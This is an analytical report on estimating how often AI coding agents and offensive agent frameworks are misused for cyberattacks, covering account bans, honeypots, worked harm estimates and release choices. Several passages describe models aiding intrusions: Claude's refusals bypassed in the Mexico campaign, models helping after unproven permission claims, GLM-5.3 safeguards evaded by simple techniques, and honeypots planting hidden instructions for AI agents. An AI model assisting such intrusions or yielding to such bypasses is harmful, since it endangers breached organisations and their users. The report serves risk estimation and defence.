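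One account scored the full 100. It belonged to a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), the group attacked around thirty organisations in 2025, with AI doing 80% to 90% of the work. The group used no more techniques than dozens of medium-risk accounts did, but it connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to free penetration-testing tools and let the agent carry out one stage after another.

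Of the 832 accounts, 80% misused Claude Code. The way the researchers chose accounts may have raised this figure, because long agent sessions probably leave more detail than a few chat messages. The figure doesn't measure what share of Claude Code's users are malicious, or show that the product attracts more than its share of attackers.

Calculating a misuse rate also requires the total number of Claude Code accounts, which the study does not give. The table shows how much the rate depends on that total and on how many malicious accounts the study left out. The totals are invented, and 666 is 80% of 832.

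| Claude Code accounts during the year | If the 666 were the only malicious ones | If there were ten times as many |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.07% | 0.7% |
| 10 million | 0.007% | 0.07% |

Anthropic could supply the missing total by publishing how many accounts were active at some point in those twelve months. A monthly figure would be too small, because the 832 accounts accumulated over a year. The result would still be a share of accounts, not people, since someone who loses one account can open another.

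### What other providers' figures leave out

OpenAI reports misuse by network, and *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, 2025) counts more than 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024. A network can contain any number of accounts, and the total includes scams and propaganda as well as hacking, so dividing it by the number of ChatGPT users would not give a meaningful rate of misuse.

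People use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to run them, according to an OpenAI figure reported in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. If so, running scams makes up at least a quarter of the use in those two categories. This doesn't show what share of all ChatGPT use is malicious, because the figure excludes uses unrelated to scams. It also describes a chatbot, and people may misuse agents more or less often.

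Providers miss some misuse because harmful and harmless requests can look the same. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the full report behind Nimmo's summary, places a "meaningful share" of threat activity in a grey zone, with requests such as modifying code or creating a website. The 2026 edition adds that attackers may use different models at different points in their work. Each company then sees only part of the work, which may look harmless.

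Stolen accounts cause a further error. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) describes criminals who collect other people's access keys for AI services. If an attacker uses a stolen key, the provider records the activity under a legitimate customer's name. A count of banned accounts could then include the victim as a malicious user.

### Criminals with coding agents

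Individual cases show what the banned accounts might have done if nobody had stopped them. Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, one person used Claude Code to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal material that included tax records and patient files. Claude refused at first, but the attacker found a lasting way around the refusals. Check Point Research reports that investigators recovered records of the activity from the attacker's servers. The records contained 1,088 prompts, which led the agent to run 5,317 commands.

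Another case involved Cursor Agent, a commercial coding agent that can run different companies' models. *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* (Coker, 2026) reports that the Aurora ransomware gang used it against ten victims in April and May 2026. The gang already had a way into each network and gave the agent jobs such as scanning for other machines. Most of the agent's commands failed at the first attempt, and some never worked. Aurora might have attacked these victims anyway, so not all ten should count as harm that Cursor Agent added.

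Cisco Talos found similar cases by studying the logs that AI tools leave on attackers' computers. Claiming permission without proof was often enough to get a model's help. Even with the full conversation, the researchers had trouble telling criminals from security testers working with a company's consent. Providers that ban accounts have the same difficulty, so their counts of banned accounts will include some honest testers and omit some criminals.

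### Agents that run on the user's own machine

OpenClaw and Hermes Agent are free, and people run them on their own computers or rented servers. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) ranks them, along with OpenCode, as the three most popular general-purpose agents. The developers of such software normally can't see how people use it. If the user also runs an open-weight model on their own hardware, no model supplier can see that use either.

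Internet scans give a rough idea of how many people use OpenClaw. The security company SecurityScorecard found 135,000 installations in February 2026. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) reports that a search of Censys data on 31 March found 63,070. Many users had probably blocked outside access after a series of security warnings, which hides an installation from scans but doesn't stop anyone from using it, so the number of users may not have halved. The count also depends on the scanning method. CyberDesserts notes that searching for programs by the name they broadcast can find a thousandth as many as identifying them by their responses.

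Both counts also miss most installations on home computers. About half of the installations visible in March were on the servers of three Chinese cloud companies.

At least two attackers have used OpenClaw. One ran Bissa Scanner, a system that broke into more than 900 targets and collected passwords and access keys. Check Point Research reports that this person used OpenClaw and Claude Code to work on the system's code and pick out the most valuable access. Cisco Talos studied the other, a Spanish speaker who built a hacking agent on OpenClaw to attack small apps inside Telegram. When the first model did not readily comply, the attacker switched to one without restrictions. The agent then copied a database with more than 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallet records.

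Unit 42 documented a Chinese-speaking attacker who connected Hermes Agent to a DeepSeek model and gave it instructions over Telegram. The agent chose targets and tried to break in by itself, but the targets' security settings stopped it. Ampcus Cyber's *Chinese-Speaking Actor Uses DeepSeek and Hermes Agent for Autonomous Cyberattacks* reports that the attacker then worked by hand, stealing data from three organisations and running commands on the systems of eleven more. Deepwatch, another security company, thinks information the agent had gathered helped the attacker switch methods quickly, so the agent may have added some harm even though it did not break into those fourteen organisations.

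| Attacker | Agent | Known result | How the case came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Claude Code | around 30 organisations attacked, some breached | Anthropic's monitoring |
| Mexico attacker | Claude Code | nine agencies breached | records on the attacker's servers |
| Aurora | Cursor Agent | used against ten victims | not reported |
| Bissa Scanner operator | Claude Code, OpenClaw | over 900 systems breached | a server left exposed |
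| Spanish-speaking attacker | OpenClaw | user database copied | logs left behind |
| Chinese-speaking attacker | Hermes Agent | failed alone; 14 organisations breached by hand | the agent exposed its own files |

The last column shows why such cases are a poor basis for a rate. According to UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*, the Hermes Agent campaign became public because the agent started a file server in its own home directory. Check Point Research says that every operation in its digest came to light through an attacker's mistake or a model provider's monitoring, and none through the victims' own defences. Neither route would expose careful attackers who use OpenClaw with a local model.

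### A lower bound without an upper one

Two known attackers among 63,070 visible OpenClaw installations would be about 1 in 31,500, or 1 in 67,500 with February's 135,000 installations. Neither fraction is a lower bound on the share of users who are malicious, because the number of attackers and the number of installations are both minimums. If many more people use OpenClaw on installations that aren't visible, the real share could be smaller than either figure.

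To put a lower bound on the share of users who are malicious, we need an upper limit on the total number of users. If we are confident that OpenClaw has had no more than 10 million users, at least 2 in 10 million, or 0.00002%, have been malicious. This bound is too low to help anyone decide whether to release an agent. Hermes Agent has only one known attacker, and we would have to guess the upper limit on its users.

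The number of attackers has no known upper bound, because nobody knows what fraction of them make a mistake that exposes them. The evidence is consistent with one in ten, in which case the two known cases would imply about 20 attackers. It is also consistent with one in a thousand, which would imply 2,000 attackers, or 1.5% of the installations visible in February.

Putting an upper bound on the malicious share would require a random sample of installations and a reliable way to tell what each one was for. If researchers examined 3,000 and found no malicious use, they could be 95% confident that the share was below about 0.1%. A scan isn't enough, because it shows that OpenClaw is running but not what the user has asked it to do. A survey of volunteers wouldn't work either, since few attackers would volunteer.

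### Decoys that count AI attackers

Researchers can also use decoy computers, known as honeypots, to count attackers. For *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) put decoys at ten internet addresses in several countries and gave some decoys names that suggested government systems.

To recognise AI agents, the researchers hid instructions in the text that the decoys sent to visitors. An ordinary attack program ignores such instructions, but a language model may follow them. A human might follow them too, so the researchers also measured how quickly each visitor replied. In their own tests, agents running GPT-4o usually answered within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read and type. They counted a visitor who followed the instructions as a potential agent, and as a confirmed one if the reply was also quick.

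| Count | Interactions | Potential agents | Confirmed agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| After three months, from *Hunting for AI Hackers* | 7,584,034 | 7 | 1 |
| By December 2025, from Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* | 16,629,593 | 14 | 3 |

Confirmed agents accounted for about one in every 5.5 million interactions. This isn't their share of attackers, because a simple program can try thousands of passwords, and one address accounted for 156,368 interactions. The 14 potential agents came from only seven addresses, so they may represent seven attackers or fewer.

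The number of potential agents per million interactions barely changed over the year, from 0.9 to 0.8. AI attacks may still have been growing, since GTG-1002's campaign and most of the activity behind Anthropic's 832 banned accounts took place that year. One explanation for the flat rate is that people with agents choose worthwhile targets instead of trying every machine on the internet. The decoys also offered only one way in, a remote login service.

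Decoys also miss agents that ignore their hidden instructions. In Reworr and Volkov's tests, the best wording worked every time, but an older wording worked on one type of agent only 6% of the time. Pasquini and colleagues point out that developers increasingly train models to resist such instructions. A decoy could therefore record fewer agents each year even if more visited.

Pasquini and colleagues, including Reworr, designed decoys that don't depend on hidden instructions. In some, the visitor has to write a short text, such as a plan for a software change, to reach a supposed prize like a set of passwords. Different models write such texts differently. Other decoys delay a reply or display a password that some frameworks automatically mask, and record the visitor's reaction to help identify the framework.

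In laboratory tests, two of these decoys identified the right model out of 15 at least 90% of the time. Another identified the right framework out of four, including OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, in 92% of runs. Agents told to hide their identity gave false names, but their writing still helped to identify them. The researchers staged these attacks with agents, so the figures don't show how often the decoys would misclassify an ordinary attack program as an agent.

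If operators put such decoys online, they could count the attacks from each framework, which would greatly improve the numerator. They still couldn't calculate the share of a framework's users who are malicious, because honest users have no reason to visit a decoy. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend that organisations with existing decoys start collecting data on agents, because policymakers have no empirical evidence for judging how large the threat is.

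### Attacks on the people who use agents

Some alarming figures about agents describe attacks against their users. ThaiCERT's *Over 91,000 AI Attack Attempts Detected, Targeting Ollama and OpenAI-Related Systems* (2026) reports 91,403 sessions between October 2025 and January 2026 on decoys that imitated AI servers. The sessions came from people and programs trying to attack such servers, and these attackers may not have used AI at all.

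The same confusion can arise with skills, small add-ons that tell an agent how to do a particular job. The security company ESET reviewed almost 900,000 skills between March and May 2026. Its *Threat Report H1 2026* (2026) classes more than 25,000 (about 2.8%) as suspicious and over 3,000 (about 0.3%) as malicious.

The 0.3% is the share of add-ons that are malicious, not the share of agent use. A single author can publish hundreds of add-ons, and some may have no users. The figure also combines two kinds of malicious skills. Some are traps that can steal data from the user who installs them, while others help the user attack someone else, with tools such as Mimikatz. ESET does not report how many of the 3,000 are of each kind. Palmer (2026), in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools*, also notes that some of these tools target unwitting users and others are offered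 to attackers.

Even the add-ons that help with attacks may have honest users, such as authorised testers. ESET also blocked some skills because they could become harmful later. One processed videos as advertised, but its author could have changed it to steal the user's access key.

At the start of the review, ESET had scanned about 60,000 skills and blocked around 600, or 1%. Three months later, the number blocked had grown fivefold to about 3,000, but the share blocked had fallen to about 0.3%. ESET was scanning many more skills by then, so neither change shows whether people were misusing agents more often.

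### Why the rates should not be pooled

The evidence on offensive agent frameworks is also limited, but it suggests a much higher share of malicious users. For example, at least a tenth of the visible copies of ARTEX appeared alongside other malicious tools. There is no comparable evidence for OpenClaw.

| Population | Nearest figure to a malicious share | Why it isn't the share of malicious users |
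|---|---|---|
| ARTEX | at least 10% of visible copies | testers also keep such tools together |
| OpenClaw | 2 known attackers, 63,070 visible installations | both numbers are minimums |
| Claude Code | about 666 banned accounts | no total number of accounts |
| Visitors to Palisade's decoys | 3 confirmed agents in 16.6 million interactions | counts attempts, and has no honest users |
| Agent add-ons | 0.3% malicious | counts add-ons, and includes traps for users |

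Combining the first two rows would produce an average that describes neither group. If 147 of the 1,465 visible ARTEX hosts (10%) and 63 of the 63,070 OpenClaw installations (0.1%) are malicious, the combined rate is 210 out of 64,535, or 0.33%. That would be about thirty times too low for a new offensive framework and about three times too high for a new office agent. It would also change whenever OpenClaw gained or lost ordinary users, even if attackers did nothing differently.

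A popular general-purpose agent may have more malicious users than an offensive framework, even if they are a much smaller share of its users. For example, if 0.1% of a general-purpose agent's 1 million users are malicious, it has 1,000 malicious users. If 10% of an offensive framework's 5,000 users are malicious, it has 500. The developer of a general-purpose agent should therefore estimate the number of malicious users as well as their share, and how many of them would otherwise have used another agent.

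Add-ons can turn a general-purpose agent into an offensive one. GTG-1002 turned Claude Code into an attack system by connecting it to free security tools, and some of the skills that ESET blocked could do much the same to other agents. Anyone who publishes such an add-on should estimate its misuse from the record of offensive frameworks, even if most people use the underlying agent for harmless tasks such as answering email.

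## Working out an estimate for a new release

Suppose a developer with a large following plans to publish an offensive agent framework in December 2026 and wants to estimate what attackers will do with it in the first year. The answer depends on what the framework automates, which models people will run it with, and what attackers would use if it didn't exist, which today is at least a free coding agent and a current model. The developer should write down these assumptions before calculating anything.

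### Choosing and weighting reference classes

Each part of the estimate needs its own reference class.

| Quantity | Closest reference class | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of any misuse | offensive agent frameworks | exploits built into attack tools |
| Time to first misuse | offensive agent frameworks | leaked malware and security-testing tools |
| Share of users who are malicious | visible copies of ARTEX | none good enough |
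| Share of misuse aimed at destruction | motives in breach databases | known campaigns with agent frameworks |

When two classes bear on the same quantity, the developer can take a weighted average of their rates. Each class's weight should depend on how closely its tools resemble the new framework, for instance in how much skill they demand, how many people heard of them, and whether they carry out a whole attack or one step. The developer should choose the weights before looking at the rates, to avoid the temptation to favour the class with the convenient answer.

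Adding up the raw cases would be a mistake, because offensive agent frameworks are the better comparison but would barely affect the result. The 2019 study of exploit code covered 2,212 vulnerabilities with a proof of concept, and attackers exploited about 365 of them. Only six frameworks have usable release dates, and two of those have a confirmed malicious use. Combining the two groups gives about 367 misused out of 2,218, or 16.5%, the same rate as for exploit code alone.

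### The time to first misuse

A survival curve shows what share of releases attackers have not yet misused at each point after release. Medical researchers use the same method in studies that end while some patients are still alive. A recent release that has not yet been misused stays in the calculation for as long as it has been tracked, then drops out without counting as either misused or safe.

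In an invented example of ten frameworks, attackers misused three, after one, three and eight months. Three more have no known misuse but are only two, five and six months old. The other four have gone a full year without known misuse. Each time attackers misuse a framework, the analyst calculates what fraction of the frameworks still under observation were not misused, then multiplies that fraction by the previous result.

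| Month | Still followed and not yet misused | Misused that month | Share that escaped | Survival curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 79% |
| 8 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 63% |

The chance of misuse within a year is therefore 37%. Dividing three by ten gives 30%, which is too low because it treats the three youngest frameworks as if they had already gone a year without misuse.

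Counting only confirmed intrusions, the curve for the six real frameworks falls to 83% after about a month, when attackers used ARTEX, and to 67% after about three months, when they used CyberStrikeAI. It then stays flat, so the estimated chance of misuse in the first year is 33%. The median time to first misuse is still unknown because fewer than half of the frameworks have a confirmed case.

The far end of such a curve is unreliable. PentAGI is the oldest of the six frameworks, and the only evidence of its misuse is an official warning almost two years after its release. If that warning counted as a confirmed case, the curve would drop from 67% to zero, because no other framework has been out long enough to compare it with.

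The method also assumes that new releases follow the same pattern as older ones. If better models now attract attackers sooner, a curve based on older frameworks will fall too slowly. A framework's observation period continues after its code is withdrawn, because attackers can keep using copies.

### The chance of any misuse

If attackers have misused k out of n comparable releases, the obvious estimate is k/n. With few releases, this can easily be 0% or 100%, and neither is believable. A common correction is (k + 1)/(n + 2), which adds two imaginary releases to the record, one misused and one not. It gives the right average if the analyst considered every rate between 0% and 100% equally likely before seeing any cases.

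Two cases in six releases give an estimate of 3/8, or 37.5%. On the same assumption, there is a 90% chance that the true rate lies between 13% and 66%. If attackers had also ignored 20 working frameworks that nobody wrote about, the estimate would be 3/28, or 11%, so finding such frameworks matters more to the estimate than the choice of formula.

The developer can now combine this rate with those for exploit code:

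| Reference class | Misused within a year | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive agent frameworks | 37.5% | 60% | 22.5% |
| Exploits built into attack tools | 37.1% | 30% | 11.1% |
| Proofs of concept | 16.5% | 10% | 1.7% |
| Weighted average | | | 35% |

Swapping the weights of agent frameworks and proofs of concept lowers the estimate to 25%. If a change of weights moved the estimate from 35% to 3%, the developer should report the classes separately, because the average would hide a disagreement between them that the data can't settle.

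The correction works badly for events that nobody has seen. If none of 60 comparable releases led to a destructive attack, it gives 1/62, or 1.6%, but the 1 in that fraction comes from the correction, not from an observed attack. An upper bound is more informative. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no attacks in 60 releases would be only about 5%, so a rate much above 5% is hard to reconcile with the record. With zero cases in n releases, the 95% upper confidence bound is about 3/n.

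This shortcut is accurate enough for about 30 releases or more. None of the eight known campaigns with published frameworks involved deliberate destruction, so the shortcut gives a bound of 37.5%, while the exact bound is 31%. The bound holds only if somebody would have noticed a destructive case. If investigators recognise only half of such cases, the bound for 60 releases doubles to 10%.

### Correcting the counts

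Famous tools are overrepresented in any list built from news reports. Starting from releases instead of attacks corrects for this. For example, a researcher could list every working framework that had at least 500 stars one month after release, then check what happened to each. Popularity has to be measured early because misuse itself makes a tool famous.

Security companies sell protection against the attacks they describe, so they gain from alarming reports. AI companies can gain too. Hughes and colleagues call warnings that make advanced AI look more powerful "criti-hype", and say they help to attract investment and favour large companies when governments regulate. These incentives don't make a report false, but the numerator should exclude forecasts and unconfirmed claims. The analyst can also calculate the rate with and without cases that rest on one company's word. Developers of attack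 tools have an incentive to play down harm, so their denials need the same care.

Misuse is first reported late, as the 20-month delay for Sliver shows. The analyst should record both when the misuse took place and when it became public, and treat the time from release to the earliest known misuse as an upper limit on the true lag. The estimate also needs correcting for a framework with no known misuse, since attackers may have started using it too recently for reports to have appeared. If reports usually take three months to appear, ARTEMIS's year without known misuse is stronger evidence that it wasn't misused in the first nine months than in the last three.

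An analyst who knows how long past cases took to become public can scale up recent counts. Suppose 40% of past cases became public within three months. If investigators have so far reported four cases from the latest quarter, the eventual total is likely to be about ten.

Some misuse never becomes public, and the proportion differs between tools. According to the FBI, ARTEX produces large amounts of conspicuous traffic, which may set off alarms even if defenders have little time to respond. Investigators probably miss more attacks when someone uses a quiet tool carefully, so comparing known cases could make the noisy tool look more dangerous than it is.

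### Estimating the attackers nobody reported

Two overlapping lists of attackers can give a rough estimate of how many are on neither. Suppose a security company has identified 30 attackers who use a framework, a government agency has identified 20, and 6 appear on both lists. The agency found 6 of the company's 30, or 20%. If it also found 20% of all attackers, there are 100 in total (30 × 20 / 6). The two lists contain 44 different attackers, so 56 would be on neither.

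Ecologists count animals this way. They mark some, release them and check how many marked ones turn up in a later catch. The method is harder to apply to attackers because it requires that the two lists cover the same population, that being on one list doesn't change the chance of being on the other, and that the analyst can tell when two names refer to the same attacker.

If the agency got many of its names from the company, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. The FBI's alert on ARTEX has this problem, because most of its case details came from companies. If the company watches cloud services and the agency hears from hospitals, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high. Halving the overlap from 6 to 3 raises the estimate to 200, and doubling it to 12 lowers the estimate to 50. Even with independent lists, chance makes any total from about 46 to 138 plausible.

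Careful attackers are the worst problem because they may have almost no chance of appearing on either list, in which case the estimate covers only careless attackers.

### From attackers to added harm

The yearly added harm is a product of six inputs:

users × malicious share × attempts per attacker × success rate × damage per success × share of the damage that would not have happened otherwise

The number of attempts and the success rate must use the same definition of an attempt. If an attempt is one sign-in, Storm-0940 made 2,900 a minute, and almost all of them may have failed. If it is one organisation attacked, there were far fewer attempts and the success rate was higher. Combining the count from one definition with the rate from the other would make the estimate very wrong.

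The last input should be a share of damage, not of attacks, so that it includes any extra damage the framework adds to attacks that would have happened anyway. It helps to estimate the harm without the new framework first, and then the harm with it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) follows this order for AI systems in general, and bases its first estimate largely on historical frequencies, incident reports and case studies.

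The same researchers also tested one of their expert reviewers by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities he had to estimate, and the reasons given for them, before sending him the draft. A developer could plant errors in an estimate in the same way to find out whether reviewers are checking it.

### The marginal-risk argument

Researchers often call added harm "marginal risk". Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, apply the idea to open-weight models. They object that it isn't enough to show that a model can help with something harmful, because a web search or an older tool might help just as much. Their assessment has six steps:

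1. Describe the threat, including who would attack and with what resources.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left some of this work incomplete. In their own preliminary assessment of automated tools for finding vulnerabilities, they judged that open models added little risk, because attackers already had tools such as Metasploit, defenders could use the same models, and the researchers knew of no malicious user who had succeeded with an open model. They reached a very different conclusion about sexual images made without the subject's consent, because open models had made these much easier for non-experts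 to produce and good defences were hard to find.

The conclusion about vulnerabilities is now out of date. Lee (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, produced working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser at roughly $1,000 each. The model started from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer, so their criticism of the safeguards deserves some caution. But attackers have also used open-weight models with ARTEX in real operations, which is the kind of evidence that was missing in 2024.

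Kapoor and colleagues stated the assumptions behind their verdict, including that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. An estimate for a framework should state such assumptions too, so that readers know to redo it if one stops holding.

The main objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that many small increases can add up to a large one. If ten frameworks are released in turn and each raises the number of successful attacks by 5% over the previous level, each developer can truthfully call the effect small, but together they raise the number by 63%. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes this problem and argues that a marginal estimate needs to be paired with a fixed limit on tolerable risk.

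*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to judge each open-weight release against the previous one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a related difficulty. AI companies choose different baselines, some based on competitors' models, so the total risk can rise without appearing in anyone's assessment.

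Estimates of marginal risk can also fall to zero when tools are interchangeable. Suppose two nearly identical frameworks together make 100 additional attacks possible each year. If either developer withdrew theirs, attackers would switch to the other and all 100 attacks would still happen. Each framework's marginal harm is therefore zero, although withdrawing both would prevent 100 attacks a year. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns of a similar problem, in which a company behaves recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to do the same.

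An estimate should give both the marginal harm, meaning what the new framework adds beyond the harm today's alternatives already make possible, and the total harm added by all such frameworks since a fixed date, such as the start of 2025. The marginal figure shows how much harm one developer can prevent by holding back a release. The total shows whether the whole series of releases has become intolerable, though a developer acting alone can do little about that.

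Both figures should be in attacks or dollars, because a percentage means little without its base. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Developers often skip the comparison. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that a model adds little risk if it only repeats what is already cheap and available, but notes that most current evaluations don't systematically compare models with such alternatives.

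### A worked estimate

The following figures are illustrative. The only observed one is the count of more than 1,600 exposed ARTEX consoles, which the FBI took from outside researchers. The estimate uses this count as a proxy for the number of users the new framework might attract.

If 5% to 50% of 1,600 installations are malicious, and each of those has one attacker, there are 80 to 800 attackers. If 1% of them aim at destruction, that is 0.8 to 8 people. Replacing the 1% with the wider starting range of 0.5% to 5% gives 0.4 to 40 people.

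If the expected number of people is 0.8, there is a 55% chance of at least one. If it is 8, at least one is almost certain. Most would probably fail to do anything serious. If each had a 5% chance per year of causing major permanent damage, the chance of at least one such attack in a year would be about 4% with 0.8 people expected and 33% with 8. Some of them would have attacked without the framework, so the chance it adds is smaller.

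For ordinary crime, the developer can assign low, middle and high values to each of the six inputs. The middle values give 256 attackers, 12,800 attempts and 384 successes a year. These successes cause $38.4 million in damage, a fifth of which ($7.7 million) would not have happened otherwise. The table shows how much that total changes when one input varies and the other five stay at their middle values.

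| Input | Low | Middle | High | Yearly added harm | Share of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installations | 800 | 1,600 | 3,200 | $3.8m to $15.4m | 4% |
| Malicious share | 5% | 16% | 50% | $2.4m to $24m | 12% |
| Attempts per attacker | 10 | 50 | 250 | $1.5m to $38m | 23% |
| Success rate | 1% | 3% | 9% | $2.6m to $23m | 11% |
| Damage per success | $10,000 | $100,000 | $1m | $0.8m to $77m | 47% |
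| Share that is added harm | 10% | 20% | 40% | $3.8m to $15.4m | 4% |

Damage per successful attempt matters most in this estimate, followed by the number of attempts. Learning exactly what share of users is malicious would remove only about an eighth of the uncertainty, although arguments about a release tend to focus on that share. This ranking depends on the invented ranges. A developer who had good insurance data on damage but no idea how many people would install the framework would get a different ranking.

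If each input's range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, each input is as likely to be three times too high as three times too low, and the errors are independent, the total has a 90% chance of lying between about $260,000 and $220 million a year. Multiplying all the low values gives $4,000 a year, and multiplying all the high ones gives $14.4 billion, but neither is a sensible bound because the six inputs are very unlikely to all be extreme in the same direction.

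The estimate still spans an 850-fold range. Narrowing the range for damage from hundredfold to tenfold would reduce that to about 230-fold, whereas knowing the malicious share exactly would only reduce it to about 570-fold. So the developer would learn more from studying how much damage break-ins do than from another internet scan.

The average of these possible outcomes is about $63 million, eight times the middle value, because a few very expensive outcomes pull it up. Anyone weighing the harm against a framework's benefits should use the average as well as the middle value. But the average depends heavily on how likely the expensive outcomes are, and there is little data on them.

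The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Attackers who try hundreds of targets probably choose them less carefully, so a high number of attempts would go with a low success rate, which would narrow the range. But if the most skilled attackers choose the richest victims, success rates and damage would rise together, which would widen the range.

### Allowing for stronger models

People will run the framework with models that don't exist yet, so the estimate shouldn't hold the success rate fixed for the whole year. Recent tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, show how quickly it can change. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Each model began with access to the network but no login details and had to gain control of the company's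 research systems.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the network had taken five months to build, and that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

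Entering 100% as the success rate would be wrong. Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%, by the same reasoning that gives the 3/n bound. More importantly, the test differed from a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was responding to alarms, and a configuration error made it easier for the models to reach protected systems. The network was also small, with no real users or cloud services.

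Some of the differences have the opposite effect. AISI notes that a better agent framework, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could improve the results. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. The safest conclusion for an estimate is that an agent could now succeed against a well-secured network. That also affects damage per success if the best-secured organisations have the most to lose.

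Attackers may not be able to use these models freely, since the public versions have safeguards. They can download open-weight models, which lag behind. Researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated the lag in October 2026. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index:

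| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | by September 2026 | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 165 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | by October 2026 | 171 |

Mantell and Stewart caution that some scores rest on only a few tests. Other measurements give somewhat different lags. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of 4–7 months for two earlier open-weight models, down from 6–10 months through most of 2025. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found a lag of only 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro in December, but that figure covers general ability, and an estimate of misuse should use a cybersecurity lag.

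OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026. If the lag stays at six to seven months, an open-weight model will match it in cybersecurity around May or June 2027, or in March if the lag is four months. The lag could change, because it depends on when a few companies choose to publish their next models. Attackers who have stolen access to a closed model, or who can get around its safeguards, don't need to wait for an open-weight one.

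A one-year estimate from December 2026 should therefore have at least two periods. In the worked example, suppose the success rate is 3% for six months and then rises to 9%. If nothing else changes, yearly added harm doubles from $7.7 million to $15.4 million.

A threefold rise is plausible because small improvements at each stage of an attack multiply. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* calculates the overall chance of success by multiplying the chances for each necessary stage. With five stages and a 60% chance at each, 8% of attacks succeed. Raising the chance at each stage to 80% increases that to 33%, more than four times as many.

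But the attacker's alternatives improve as well. A free coding agent with the new model may do most of what the offensive framework does, so the share of damage that the framework adds could fall. If that share drops from 20% to 10% in the second half of the year, yearly added harm is $9.6 million, only a quarter more than the original estimate. The total damage done with the framework still doubles, from $38.4 million to $76.8 million. Stronger models can therefore make a framework's users much more dangerous while making the framework itself less important. If attackers still need the framework's specialised parts, the added share stays at 20% and the $15.4 million figure is the better estimate.

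## Choosing how to release, and what to watch afterwards

The worked estimate of $7.7 million a year in added harm assumes that the developer publishes the whole framework for anyone to copy. The developer could instead publish it later, publish only part of it, limit who can use it or keep it private. These choices change different inputs of the estimate, and all of them leave honest users worse off.

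| Option | Inputs it can lower | Cost to defenders and researchers | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full open release | none | none | ARTEX, CyberStrikeAI |
| Delayed release after a warning | success rate | months without the tool | the PHP flaws of October 2026 |
| Release without the most dangerous parts | success rate, added share | weaker tests, results nobody can reproduce | benchmarks of agents with parts removed |
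| Vetted users only | number of users, malicious share | small teams and many countries lose access | Cobalt Strike, Nighthawk, Brute Ratel |
| Hosted service with logging | malicious share, attempts per attacker | clients' weaknesses pass through another company | account bans by model suppliers |
| No release | number of users | the whole benefit | attackers who build their own agents |

### Open, delayed and partial release

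Developers who publish everything usually add a licence and a warning notice, but these do little to reduce the malicious share, because someone willing to commit a crime with a tool will also ignore its licence. ARTEX came with the open-source licence AGPL-3.0, according to YAC News. This licence requires people to share their changes in some circumstances but lets them use the code for any purpose. CyberStrikeAI's notice limited use to systems that the user owned or had permission to test, and The Hacker News observes that it did little to stop attackers.

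A restrictive licence can still help later, because it gives the owner a legal claim against people who copy the tool without permission. Cobalt Strike's owner used such a claim in court. A developer who has already let everyone copy and change the code has mostly given up this claim.

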